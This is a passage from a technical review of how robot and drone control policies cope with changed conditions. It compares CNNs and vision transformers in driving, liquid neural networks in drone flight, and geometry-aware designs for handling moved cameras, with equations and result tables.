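The researchers conclude that multi-frame policies are more resilient to the first change, because the multi-frame ViT's success rate fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%. But that model already failed in nearly four in ten runs under its training condition. The single-frame ViT dropped much more, yet still succeeded slightly more often after the first change (63.3%).

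The copycat problem may explain why these policies drove so poorly in the environment where they had trained. The policies may also have needed different training settings, since the study used the same learning rate for all the models in a comparison.

An experiment by Amini and colleagues makes the first explanation plausible. They trained policies on an event camera, which records only changes in brightness, so its signal depends strongly on the car's own movement. On a real test track, a policy trained on human driving needed an average of 28 interventions, or 18 when recovery examples were added. When the simulated car took a random steering action before each training image, its movement no longer indicated the correct steering, and interventions fell to 6.5. Mallak and Maalouf do not describe a similar step for their multi-frame policies. Their result is therefore a reason to look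 at how such policies are trained, but not good evidence that a single frame is enough for driving.

### Why the rankings differ

The two comparisons differ in almost every respect that could affect an architecture's ranking:

| Part of the design | 21-network comparison | Factor comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Main training data | summer and winter | dry rural summer days |
| Networks without pre-training | 9 CNNs and 12 patch networks | one single-frame CNN, ViT and fully connected network |
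| Tuning | separate for each network | same learning rate within each comparison |
| End of training | after a fixed number of steps | when validation error stops improving |
| Image augmentation | brightness and colour | none described |
| Recovery examples | yes | none described |
| Control | steering only | steering and throttle |
| Runs without failure under shift | CNNs 71%, patch networks 72% | CNN 40%, ViT 57% |

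Unequal tuning may have affected the comparison, but it doesn't clearly favour the ViT. Lechner and colleagues found that CNNs generally predicted well over a wider range of settings than patch networks did, so a shared learning rate should be more likely to harm the ViT. It could still have been a poor choice for the particular CNN that Mallak and Maalouf used. That CNN completed every run in its training condition, so any harm was visible only after the environment changed.

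Model size could explain much of the gap. In the 21-network comparison, the larger ViT completed 78% of the shifted runs and the smaller one 66%. Mallak and Maalouf describe their CNN and ViT as comparable in size but give no parameter counts. Their ViT took about 2.4 times as long per image.

The choice of CNN could matter as much. Among the nine CNNs in the 21-network comparison, success under shift ranged from 60% to 77%, a spread about as wide as the gap between Mallak and Maalouf's CNN and ViT. Of those 21 networks, the larger ViT outperformed ResNet-18 by 18 points, but ConvNeXt outperformed the smaller ViT by 11 points, so one network from each family is too few to decide which family is more robust.

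Varied training data might reduce the influence of architecture. Data from both summer and winter provides some evidence that the colour of the roadside doesn't affect the correct steering. With summer data alone, whether the policy ignores that colour depends more on the network's inductive bias. Neither study varied training data and architecture together, so neither can test this.

The earlier paper by Mallak and colleagues makes training variety a less likely explanation. Its policies also learned only from dry rural summer days, yet its CNN averaged 0.55 under shift. Mallak and colleagues write that "transformer-based variants performed similarly", but give no scores for them. The policies' training data did include recovery examples, as in the 21-network comparison. CNNs and transformers were about equal in both studies that used such examples, and far apart in the one that mentions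 none. Recovery examples could plausibly help weaker networks more, because those networks stray from the lane more often in unfamiliar conditions.

A weak CNN baseline fits the evidence at least as well. The CNN's average success fell from about 55% in the earlier paper to 40% in the factor study. A different scoring rule could explain some of the drop, but policies that used all BLIP-2 features rose from 84% to 88.5%, so the scoring and the tests probably did not become much harder overall. Something specific to the CNN, or to training without pre-trained features, seems to have changed.

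The published results don't show whether the CNN did worse because it was a weak network or because its training data lacked recovery examples. A decisive experiment would be to train several sizes of CNN and ViT with and without recovery examples, on one season and on two, and repeat each training run with different random seeds. If the ViT still did better when all the networks had recovery examples and were tuned separately, the architecture would be a much better explanation for its advantage.

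## Liquid neural networks in drone flight and driving

Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests showed that giving a policy more past frames does not by itself make it reliable. Liquid neural networks handle the past differently, as recurrent networks whose neurons change how fast they respond as the input changes. Their developers argue that this helps a policy pick out what matters to the task. In the best-known test, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained drone policies by imitation in a wood and flew them on a university campus. They concluded that only liquid networks were this robust to the change of setting.

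### How a liquid neuron changes its speed

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, describe each neuron by a differential equation, which gives the rate at which the neuron's state x changes:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\left[\frac{1}{\tau}+f(x,I)\right]x+f(x,I)\,A$$

Here I is the input, such as the features that a CNN has extracted from a camera image. The term −x/τ makes the state decay towards zero when no input arrives, at a speed set by the time constant τ. The two terms containing f add up to f(A − x), which pulls the state towards a learned value A. The function f is a small neural network, and a strong input raises its output. Because f multiplies x as well as A, the input affects both where the state goes and how quickly it gets there. The neuron's effective time constant is

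$$\tau_{\text{sys}}=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau f(x,I)}$$

If τ is 1 second and a weak input gives f = 0.25, the effective time constant is 0.8 seconds, and the state covers about 12% of the distance to its new resting value in 0.1 seconds. If a strong input gives f = 9, the time constant falls to 0.1 seconds, and the state covers about 63% of the distance in the same time. An ordinary continuous-time recurrent network has the same decay term, but its time constant stays fixed.

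Hasani and colleagues proved that each neuron's state and time constant stay within fixed limits however large the input becomes. Glare in the camera therefore can't make a neuron's state grow without limit, though the resulting action can still be wrong.

The equation has no simple exact solution because f depends on x, so a numerical solver advances it in small steps:

$$x(t+\Delta t)=\frac{x(t)+\Delta t\,f A}{1+\Delta t\,(1/\tau+f)}$$

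If f stays constant at 9, A = 1 and the state starts at 0, the exact state after a tenth of a second is 0.57. The solver gives 0.45 in one step and 0.55 in ten shorter steps, so greater accuracy requires more computation at every camera frame.

### The closed-form version and the LSTM

Closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs) avoid the solver. They approximate the solution with a formula that contains the elapsed time t directly:

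$$x(t)=\sigma(-f t)\odot g+\left[1-\sigma(-f t)\right]\odot h$$

The networks f, g and h receive the state and the input, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The result is a blend of g and h. With f = 2, h has a weight of 0.55 after 0.1 seconds and 0.88 after one second. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), an overview of such models, reports that CfCs matched the accuracy of the original liquid networks with much less computation.

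The usual comparison is with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used recurrent network that works in discrete steps. In the form given by Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, it updates its memory c by

$$c_t=r_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot \tilde c_t$$

where r is the share of the old memory to keep, i is the share of new content to add, and c̃ is that new content. Zong and colleagues suggest that adaptive time constants may be the key reason for the robustness reported for liquid networks. But an LSTM also computes r from the current input, so it too can forget faster when the scene changes.

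LSTMs and liquid networks differ more clearly in how they treat time. An LSTM that keeps 90% of its memory at each step has 73% left after three steps, whether those steps took a tenth of a second or a whole second. A liquid network can calculate the decay from the elapsed time. This could matter on a drone, where a slow onboard computer may process images at a different rate from the one used in training.

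### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

A neural circuit policy arranges liquid neurons in four sparsely connected layers, an idea taken from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Sensory neurons receive the image features and pass them to interneurons. Command neurons have recurrent connections and hold the memory, and motor neurons produce the action.

In 2020, Lechner and co-authors trained a 19-neuron version for lane keeping by imitation. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was more robust than a CNN alone, a 64-neuron LSTM and an ordinary 64-neuron continuous-time network. The last two were fully connected, so they differed from it in neuron type, neuron count and wiring all at once.

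Farsang and colleagues varied these factors separately. They trained every policy by imitation on summer and winter drives, including VISTA's recovery examples, and put the same CNN design in front of each. They then tested the policies in VISTA in the same two seasons, with image noise that was absent from training. The table gives crash rates at the stronger of two noise levels, with 125 runs per season.

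| Neurons | Wiring | Parameters | Summer crashes | Winter crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 liquid | sparse | 1,833 | 11% | 1% |
| 19 liquid | full | 6,365 | 18% | 2% |
| 19 ordinary | sparse | 482 | 20% | 8% |
| 64 ordinary | sparse | 1,828 | 5% | 3% |
| 64 ordinary | full | 8,320 | 68% | 25% |

Wiring made the largest difference. Among the networks with 64 ordinary neurons, sparse wiring cut the summer crash rate from 68% to 5%, but it also removed more than three-quarters of the parameters.

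The evidence for the liquid neuron itself is weaker. With the same 19-neuron wiring, liquid neurons crashed less often than ordinary ones, but they had almost four times as many parameters. When the parameter counts matched, the liquid network crashed in about 15 of 250 runs and the ordinary one in about 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. Farsang and colleagues conclude that liquid neurons make driving more robust, but their results better support the claim that liquid neurons steer more smoothly. In the parameter-matched pair without noise, the liquid network's greatest rate of change in steering was on average 26 to 30% lower than the ordinary network's.

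### Flying to a red chair

Chahine and colleagues collected demonstrations from a human pilot who flew a quadrotor towards targets in a wood in summer, autumn and winter. The targets included a camping chair, a storage box and a remote-controlled car. The policies received only colour images from the onboard camera.

The study compared six ways of processing the image sequence. An LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters across time, worked in discrete steps. GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN combined a recurrent network with a differential equation. The two liquid designs were a neural circuit policy (NCP) and a CfC, both with sparse four-layer wiring.

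In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair already in view. It had to come within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of the image for ten seconds. A flight failed if the drone lost sight of the chair for good or took more than 30 seconds to reach it. Each policy flew 40 times in the training wood, at another spot in the wood, on a campus lawn and on a brick patio. The patio also held other chairs, some of them red. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 40.

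| Policy | Training wood | Other spot in the wood | Campus lawn | Patio with other chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NCP (liquid) | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| CfC (liquid) | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |

The CfC clearly outperformed the LSTM on campus, succeeding in 63 of 80 flights compared with 36. The NCP succeeded in 44, but its lead over the LSTM could be due to chance, and it did slightly worse than the LSTM on the lawn. The table is therefore better evidence that this CfC outperforms the LSTM than that liquid networks in general do.

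GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN did worse than the LSTM in the campus tests, so describing a network's state by a differential equation was not enough to outperform it. The liquid policies also had special wiring, as in the 2020 driving study, so it is hard to attribute their success to the neurons. The flight counts do not measure variation between training runs.

In a second test, the drone started further from the chair, which stood in shade in the training wood. Each network made ten flights from each distance. From 20 metres, twice the usual training distance, the CfC succeeded nine times, the ODE-RNN once and the LSTM never. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice and none of the non-liquid policies reached the chair.

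The researchers also changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and noise of recorded images and calculated how far each policy's predicted flight path moved. The CfC's path moved least under all four changes. This open-loop test measures consistency, which doesn't guarantee that a policy reaches the chair.

### Do the networks learn what causes the pilot's actions?

Chahine and colleagues explain the results by arguing that liquid networks capture the causal structure of a task, and that a network which does so will remain robust in new surroundings. If so, liquid networks would be less prone to causal confusion.

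Part of the theoretical case is that the liquid equation resembles a dynamic causal model. Such models come from brain imaging and describe how brain regions influence one another and how outside input changes those influences. The input to a liquid network similarly drives the state and changes how it evolves. Later work by the same group cites a 2021 paper by Vorbach and co-authors, *Causal navigation by continuous-time neural networks*, for the stronger claim that liquid networks provably learn causal representations.

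A liquid network's equation can represent causes, but training may not find the right ones. Relying on a false cue such as a brake light can still reduce the imitation error, so the network also needs demonstrations that separate false cues from true causes, or something else that makes it rely on the true ones.

The second kind of evidence is attention maps, which estimate how strongly each part of the image affects the policy. Chahine and colleagues used these maps to examine the policies and report that the liquid ones dropped irrelevant features. The driving experiment by Farsang and colleagues gives two reasons for caution. First, their maps came from the CNN in front of the recurrent network, and sparse wiring produced maps focused on the road with both liquid and ordinary neurons. Second, the sparse liquid network had the most stable maps under noise, but at the stronger noise level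 it crashed at least as often as the ordinary network of the same size.

The flights are better evidence because they include a real intervention: placing the chair on a patio changes the background without changing what the pilot would do. Chahine and colleagues also planned flights with the chair rotated or partly hidden, which tests whether a policy depends on one particular view of the target. The CfC's 27 successes on the patio suggest that it relied less on the background than the LSTM did. They don't show why, and a network could gain the same advantage by damping the effects of unfamiliar input.

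### Shorter memory and fewer directions

Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, propose an explanation of that kind. They trained recurrent policies by imitation on two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The study varied the matrix W of recurrent weights, which determines how the network's previous state affects its next one:

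$$W=(W_1W_2)\odot M$$

W₁ and W₂ are narrow matrices whose width r, the rank, limits how many independent directions can carry information from one step to the next. M is a fixed random mask of ones and zeros that removes some connections. Lowering the rank and removing connections both simplify the network, but they affect errors differently.

Suppose the network has 64 neurons and an unfamiliar image disturbs their state in a random direction. If W has full rank and preserves lengths, the whole disturbance carries over to the next step. If W has rank 5 and preserves lengths only in the five directions it keeps, on average 5/64 of the disturbance's squared length remains, or about 28% of its length. Randomly removing connections also weakens the disturbance, but spreads what remains over more directions.

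The experiments were consistent with this account. In Seaquest, the best policies under normal conditions were high-rank LSTMs and CfCs that kept most of their connections. Averaged over five kinds of shift, the best were low-rank CfCs that kept most of their connections. Low-rank versions of the other recurrent networks also did about as well as, or better than, high-rank versions under shift. Removing many connections did not provide the same robustness.

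Tumma and colleagues found that, even at full rank, trained CfCs had recurrent weights that amplified disturbances less than those of LSTMs, and the influence of old inputs faded faster. They argue that a short memory helps in these games because the right action depends mostly on the last few frames, while a longer memory can pick up accidental patterns. A short memory doesn't fully protect against this, since a policy can still copy its previous action from the last two frames.

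This account does not depend on causal understanding. The evidence for it is also more direct than an attention map, because the researchers changed the rank and measured the effect on closed-loop performance. It is less certain that the account explains the drone flights, since Atari games differ greatly from outdoor flight.

It also seems to conflict with the driving results, where sparse wiring helped. One possible reason is that a neural circuit policy doesn't remove connections at random. Only its command neurons have recurrent connections, and the driving networks had 6 or 21 command neurons, compared with 64 recurrent neurons in the ordinary fully connected network. That wiring may limit the number of directions much as a low rank does.

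### From photographs of a room to real flight

A follow-up study by Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, gives more detail on size, tuning and repeated training. They trained drone policies by imitation entirely in simulation. They built the simulation with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene by fitting millions of soft, coloured blobs to photographs and can then render it from new viewpoints. They used 430 phone pictures of an indoor flight room and added a red or blue sphere to the scene. The expert was a control program that knew the sphere's exact position. It flew the drone up to the sphere, then turned left if the sphere was red and right if it was blue.

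All the policies used the same CNN design as a front end. The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each policy, trained the best combination five times, and used the network with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. The policies were therefore well matched in front end and tuning effort, but not in size. The recurrent part had 12,300 parameters in the liquid policies (CfCs) and 308,000 in the LSTM. Testing a smaller LSTM would have shown whether the larger one had overfitted to the simulated room.

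One liquid policy was trained on images recorded at irregular intervals, equivalent to 1 to 10 per second, while the others were trained on images recorded at a constant rate. The real drone made about 2.6 decisions per second. The table gives the share of first targets completed, from 100 simulated runs and 40 flights in each real setting.

| Policy | Simulated room | Real room | Outdoor lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
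| Liquid, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| Liquid, 3 images per second | 79% | 55% | not tested |
| Liquid, 9 images per second | 64% | 55% | not tested |
| LSTM, 3 images per second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The fairest comparison is between the liquid policy and the LSTM, both trained at three images per second. They did about equally well in simulation, but in the real room the liquid policy succeeded in 22 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 5. The lawn result combines the effects of the liquid network and the irregular intervals.

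The advantage looks less dependable when training is repeated. In a plainer simulator, the researchers trained five liquid policies and five LSTMs that also received the elapsed time as an input, then counted how many of a course's 100 targets each reached. Two liquid policies averaged about 94 targets, but the other three averaged between 4.5 and 7.2. The LSTMs averaged between 0.6 and 9.9. The mean was 41 for the liquid policies and 6 for the LSTMs, but the medians were 7.2 and 6.2. Quach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to architecture, but they had not retuned the LSTM for its extra input. In a harder single-target test in the same simulator, the ordinary LSTM averaged 95% success over five training runs and the irregular-interval liquid policy averaged 89%.

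The training data mattered at least as much, and liquid networks still needed recovery examples and realistic images. When the researchers halved the range of starting views, so that the target never began near the edge of the image, the liquid policies' average fell from 41 targets to 5. Policies trained on the plain simulator's images also failed in the photorealistic room, where none of the four, liquid or not, completed more than 23% of first targets.

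### When the control loop slows down

Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus are co-authors of every liquid-network experiment described so far, so work by other groups is particularly important. *LNN-Fly* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), from a separate group in China, tested liquid networks on drones that avoid obstacles. It is not a replication of the flights to the red chair, because its policies used laser distance readings instead of camera images and did not learn by imitation. Huang and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator that let them calculate how each action affected later speed, safety and smoothness.

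The study tested how well a policy trained to act 30 times a second performs when it has to run more slowly or use old sensor readings. LNN-Fly is a modified CfC that receives the true time since its last update. A second version always uses a thirtieth of a second instead. The table gives the number of successes in 20 simulated flights.

| Policy | 30 updates per second | 30 per second, new sensor reading every fifth update | 8 per second | 5 per second |
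|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNN-Fly | 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| LNN-Fly, fixed time step | 20 | 19 | 15 | 5 |
| Standard CfC | 20 | 17 | 18 | 10 |
| LSTM | 20 | 11 | 15 | 0 |

At five updates per second, using the correct time step raised LNN-Fly's successes from 5 to 12 out of 20 flights. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, but successes also rose, from 7 to 14, in a second test where the update rate switched between 30 and 5 per second. The standard CfC also succeeded 14 times in the second test, so LNN-Fly's other changes had little visible effect there.

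Timing can't explain the results in the second column, because every policy ran at the update rate it was trained with. The fixed-step version still succeeded 19 times and the LSTM only 11, so the liquid design had some other advantage when sensor readings were out of date. Testing an LSTM that received the elapsed time would have helped separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues also flew LNN-Fly on a real drone in an indoor corridor, at 10 and 30 updates per second, and it completed all 20 flights without a collision. Those flights confirm that the policy transfers to a real drone, but no LSTM flew the same course, so they don't show how much the liquid network contributed.

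## Moving the camera: architectures with geometry built in

Liquid networks build an assumption about time into a policy, while other designs build in assumptions about space and are usually tested by moving the camera. In the real-robot trials by Xie and colleagues, a new camera direction halved the success rate. Newer pre-trained models have the same weakness. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 49% of simulated trials from the familiar camera position, but only 30% when the cameras moved 60 to 90 degrees around the scene.

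### One cup, two cameras

Suppose a gripper has to reach a cup 20 centimetres in front of it. In robot coordinates, with the first axis pointing forward and the second to the left, the correct motion is (20, 0). Camera A looks straight down, and in its image the cup appears to the right of the gripper. Camera B also looks straight down but is rotated a quarter turn, so the cup appears above the gripper. Nothing on the table has changed, and the correct motion is still (20, 0). A policy trained only with camera A may have learned that right in the image means forward and up means left. With camera B, it would then move the gripper by (0, 20) and end up about 28 centimetres from the cup.

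A policy is invariant to a change g if the change leaves its output the same:

$$\pi(g\cdot o)=\pi(o)$$

A moved camera calls for invariance, as long as the policy gives its actions in robot coordinates. A policy is equivariant if its output changes in the same way as the scene s:

$$\pi(g\cdot s)=g\cdot\pi(s)$$

*SEIL* (2022) uses this formula for robot policies that respect rotations and mirror images. If the whole scene rotates a quarter turn anticlockwise around the gripper, the correct motion rotates with it, from (20, 0) to (0, 20).

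A policy can't determine which of the two rules applies from an image of the cup and gripper alone. Camera A's view of the turned scene is the same as camera B's view of the original scene, yet the correct motions differ. The policy must be given the camera's pose or infer it from something else in view, such as the robot's base.

*Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that policies often infer the camera's position from the background. The paper uses two versions of six simulated tasks. In one version, the robot, table and floor keep the same relative positions. In the other, these positions vary, so a policy can no longer infer the camera's position from the background. ACT, a transformer that predicts chunks of actions, did worse on all six tasks when the positions varied.

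One way to make a policy more robust to camera movement is to give it the camera's geometry. Each pixel comes with a Plücker ray, which describes its line of sight with six numbers. Three give the direction d and three the moment m = p × d, where p is the camera's position. In one study, adding these rays raised the success rate in all 18 combinations of three policies and six tasks, by 0.4 to 34.8 percentage points.

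### Three design choices in one policy

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, argue that a policy needs to know where the things in the image are relative to the robot, rather than where the camera is. They tested this by changing one component of a policy at a time. An encoder turns each image patch into a token, a vector of features. An action head then attends to the tokens and generates a chunk of actions by flow matching. The study varied three parts:

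- Compression: the policy keeps every token or pools them into a single vector.
- Encoder: the policy uses a ResNet-18, a frozen DINOv2, a fine-tuned DINOv2, or a fine-tuned DINOv2 whose tokens also attend to tokens from other cameras.
- Position encoding: each token carries its row and column in the image, or its three-dimensional position in robot coordinates and its time step.

The full policy, VGP, keeps every token, lets tokens from different cameras attend to one another and uses robot coordinates. In the table, each row from "Spatial softmax" to "Image positions" is VGP with one component replaced. The cabinet columns show how far the policy opened a door, as a percentage of the expert's opening. The can and assembly columns show success rates. "Random" means camera positions varied in both training and testing, and the last column averages the three random-camera results. All figures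 are means over three training runs.

| Policy | Cabinet, fixed camera | Cabinet, random | Can, random | Assembly, random | Average, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGP | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 | 63.5 |
| Spatial softmax pooling | 55.2 | 33.4 | 56.0 | 22.7 | 37.4 |
| Max pooling | 60.0 | 35.1 | 61.3 | 22.7 | 39.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 67.2 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 63.6 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 29.0 | 58.9 |
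| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 67.6 | 59.3 | 93.3 | 32.0 | 61.5 |
| Image positions | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 | 44.1 |
| Diffusion Policy | 56.1 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 12.4 |
| ACT | 58.9 | 39.2 | 35.3 | 20.0 | 31.5 |

Changing the encoder lowered performance by 2 to 6 points on average, and even the small ResNet did well. Pooling the tokens lowered performance by 24 to 26 points, and using image positions lowered it by 19.

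The losses from pooling and from using image positions overlap. A single vector for a whole image has no single location in the room, so pooling also removes most of what the robot coordinates provide. The version that kept every token but gave each one just an image position scored 44.1, only 4 to 7 points more than pooling. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having many tokens and knowing where each one is in the room.

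Diffusion Policy is a weaker comparison because it differs from VGP in several components. Its spatial softmax pooling can't explain its score of 1.3 on the can task, because the VGP variant with the same pooling scored 56.0. Jiang and colleagues had measured 23.1% for Diffusion Policy on a version of the same task, without camera information. ACT scored higher in the newer study than in theirs, so the newer test is unlikely to have been simply harder. The large gap between VGP and Diffusion Policy may partly reflect a poorly performing baseline.

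### Positions measured from the gripper

To place a token in robot coordinates, VGP takes the pixel u at the centre of its patch and the distance z that a depth sensor or depth-estimation network gives for that pixel:

$$p=R_c\,(z\,K^{-1}u)+t_c$$

K describes the lens, and R_c and t_c are the camera's orientation and position relative to the robot. The cup appears at different pixels in cameras A and B, but the formula gives the same position relative to the robot for both. For example, the gripper might be at 30 centimetres along the forward axis and the cup at 50 centimetres.

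VGP then uses rotary position encoding. Before attention compares one token's query with another's key, the encoding turns parts of both vectors by angles proportional to the tokens' coordinates. For a single coordinate x and a fixed frequency ω,

$$\big(\mathrm{Rot}(\omega x_i)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(\mathrm{Rot}(\omega x_j)\,k\big)=q^{\top}\,\mathrm{Rot}\big(\omega(x_j-x_i)\big)\,k$$

The two positions affect attention from the gripper's token to the cup's token only through their difference, 50 − 30 = 20 centimetres, whichever camera took the picture. The policy treats height, sideways position and time in the same way. It also gives each planned action a position, the point the gripper would reach by following the plan up to that step. MAGICAL's egocentric view was a simpler way to measure a scene relative to the robot.

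The encoding does not make the policy fully invariant. A mug still looks different from the side and from above, and a handle visible to one camera may be hidden from another. The encoded position differences are also measured along the robot's axes, so they stay the same when the whole scene shifts but change when it rotates.

This approach also depends on accurate measurements. If the recorded camera direction is wrong by 1 degree, a point one metre away appears about 1.7 centimetres from its true place. The gripper's position comes from the robot itself, so the error doesn't cancel when the policy compares the point with the gripper. In simulation, VGP tolerated the calibration error that Nakura and colleagues expect on a real robot, about 1 centimetre and 1 degree, but its performance fell as they added noise to the depth readings. They had trained it without either error and expect that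 adding such noise to the training data would help.

They also compared VGP with two other ways to supply camera geometry, using the same encoder and action head. Plücker rays averaged 43.4 with random cameras, no better than image positions alone. This conflicts with the gains Jiang and colleagues found, possibly because the newer policies also receive the gripper's position, which can help them infer the camera's position. "Canonical views", which use depth to redraw the scene from standard camera positions, averaged 48.9. Canonical views are the fairer comparison for VGP's 63.5, because Plücker rays and image positions don't give the policy depth.

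These averages measure how well a policy performs with varied cameras, but the test cameras came from the same range as the training cameras. In a separate cabinet test with cameras outside that range, VGP scored 51.4, canonical views 45.6 and Plücker rays 29.8. VGP still scored highest, but it dropped 13 points, more than canonical views (7) or Plücker rays (10).

### Choosing a frame for the action

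Geometry can also enter where the policy produces its output. Most VLAs express actions in fixed world coordinates, so pulling a drawer open by 10 centimetres is (10, 0) if the drawer faces one way and (0, 10) if it faces another. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, instead let the policy predict a rotation R from the observation and then a motion in the rotated frame:

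$$\Delta x_t=R_t\,\Delta x_t^{\text{local}}$$

Both drawers can now share the local motion (10, 0), with a different R for each. To encourage such sharing, the policy composes its local motions from 16 learned patterns for moving and 16 for turning. Training compares only the final action with the expert's, so nobody has to label the correct frame. The ablations give average success on LIBERO:

| Action head | Success |
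|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% |
| Local frame only | 94.7% |
| Shared patterns only, in world coordinates | 94.4% |
| Local frame and shared patterns | 96.9% |
| The same, with a penalty that keeps patterns distinct | 97.4% |
| The same, with a further penalty on abrupt frame changes | 97.7% |

The frame and the patterns help much more together than separately. Measurements suggest this is because the patterns help the learned frame align with the demonstrated motion. With the frame alone, the angle between the motion and the frame's nearest axis averaged about 33 to 36 degrees, no better than the roughly 32 degrees expected from a randomly oriented frame. Adding the patterns reduced the angle to between 11 and 19 degrees.

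The ablations cover only familiar conditions, so they don't show whether the frame helps when the camera moves. On LIBERO-Plus, which adds seven kinds of change to LIBERO, the full policy succeeded in 69.7% of trials with moved cameras and 66.0% with new robot starting poses. The best rival scores were 66.4% and 50.3%. But the rivals use other pre-trained models, and the full policy also led by 10 points under changed lighting, where the choice of frame should hardly matter. Some of its advantage probably comes from the pre-trained model or its training. The policy also predicts the frame from the image, and the network doesn't guarantee that this prediction will be correct when the camera is unfamiliar.

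### A policy that turns with the scene

*SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds strict rotational symmetry into the action head. It freezes the vision-language part of NVIDIA's VLA, GR00T N1.5, and trains a new head on top. Every feature inside the head is either a number, which stays the same when the scene rotates, or a three-dimensional vector, which rotates with the scene.

The head can use only operations that preserve this distinction. It can add vectors, scale them and compare them by their inner products, which depend only on lengths and angles. It can't apply an ordinary activation function to each coordinate. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero changes (1, −1) to (1, 0), which a quarter turn then takes to (0, 1). Turning (1, −1) first gives (1, 1), which the function doesn't change. The two results differ, so the function is not equivariant. SAVLA instead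 applies its activation along a learned direction that turns with the scene.

The frozen vision-language network does not follow this rule, so a small CNN estimates how far the scene has turned, and the software warps the image back to the familiar orientation. The software also uses this estimate to rotate a set of points on the table, which the head uses to determine where each image patch belongs.

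The baseline used the same frozen network and demonstrations as SAVLA and had a similar number of trainable weights (101 million versus 103 million). The test moved the camera around the workspace and converted the robot's readings and actions to match, which is equivalent to turning the whole scene. The table shows success on LIBERO-Goal, a group of LIBERO tasks. The first column averages 13 camera angles, including zero.

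| Policy | Up to 30 degrees | 35 and 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 41.5% | 1.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 with image correction | 63.5% | not reported |
| SAVLA without image correction | 46.0% | not reported |
| GR00T N1.5 trained on warped images | 69.1% | 24.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 trained on newly rendered views | 74.5% | 59.2% |
| SAVLA | 90.4% | 64.5% |

SAVLA gained 49 points under rotation, compared with 5 points across all four groups of LIBERO tasks without rotation. This is good evidence that a built-in symmetry helps against the corresponding shift. The equivariant head needed the image correction to achieve the 49-point gain, and the correction alone gave less than half of it.

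The comparison with augmentation is less clear. The augmented policies trained for no longer than the original, even though they had more views to learn. SAVLA also relies on augmentation, because its CNN learned to estimate angles from artificially rotated images. On the long LIBERO tasks, it raised success under rotation from 22.7% to only 25.4%.

On a real robot, SAVLA averaged 57.1% success across seven angles on a pick-and-place task, and the baseline averaged 47.9%. With 140 trials each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. SAVLA's success rate fell from 75% with no rotation to 45% at 30 degrees in either direction, so the symmetry was far from exact in practice.

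### When the symmetry is wrong

The image correction is one source of inexactness because it treats everything as lying flat on the table, which distorts tall objects, especially at larger angles. When Li and colleagues replaced the warped image with a true view from the original camera position, success in the simulated test rose from 90.4% to 97.3%. Supplying the true angle but keeping the warped image raised it only to 90.9%.

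A symmetry can also be wrong for the task. Turning a full cup about a vertical axis changes the direction of the reach, but tipping it over spills the contents. Mirroring the motion that tightens a screw loosens it instead. Even a rotation about the vertical axis can put an object out of the robot's reach, which is why Li and colleagues limited their main test to 30 degrees. *Canonical Policy* (2025) compared symmetry under rotation about the vertical axis with symmetry under all three-dimensional rotations. Success averaged 58.3% with the narrower symmetry and 56.0% with the broader one, a small difference in the expected direction.

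*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park et al., 2022) distinguishes incorrect symmetries, which can make a model worse, from "extrinsic" ones, which don't exactly match the problem but can still help. A mismatch commonly arises when a camera views a table at an angle, because rotating the scene doesn't simply rotate the image.

Equivariance also helps less when the scene hardly varies. *EfficientFlow* (2025) compares an equivariant policy with Diffusion Policy on four tasks whose starting positions vary little. The equivariant policy averaged 62.9% and Diffusion Policy 56.3%, with almost all the difference coming from one task.

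Sensor requirements are a more common obstacle. SAVLA needs the camera's geometry and the position of the table. VGP needs depth and calibration during both training and use. In *EquiBot*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2024) build rotation, position and size into their policy, but it needs three-dimensional points from only the relevant objects. They report that it did better in unfamiliar arrangements than a diffusion policy trained on rotated, shifted and rescaled copies of the data.

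### Varied cameras instead of built-in geometry

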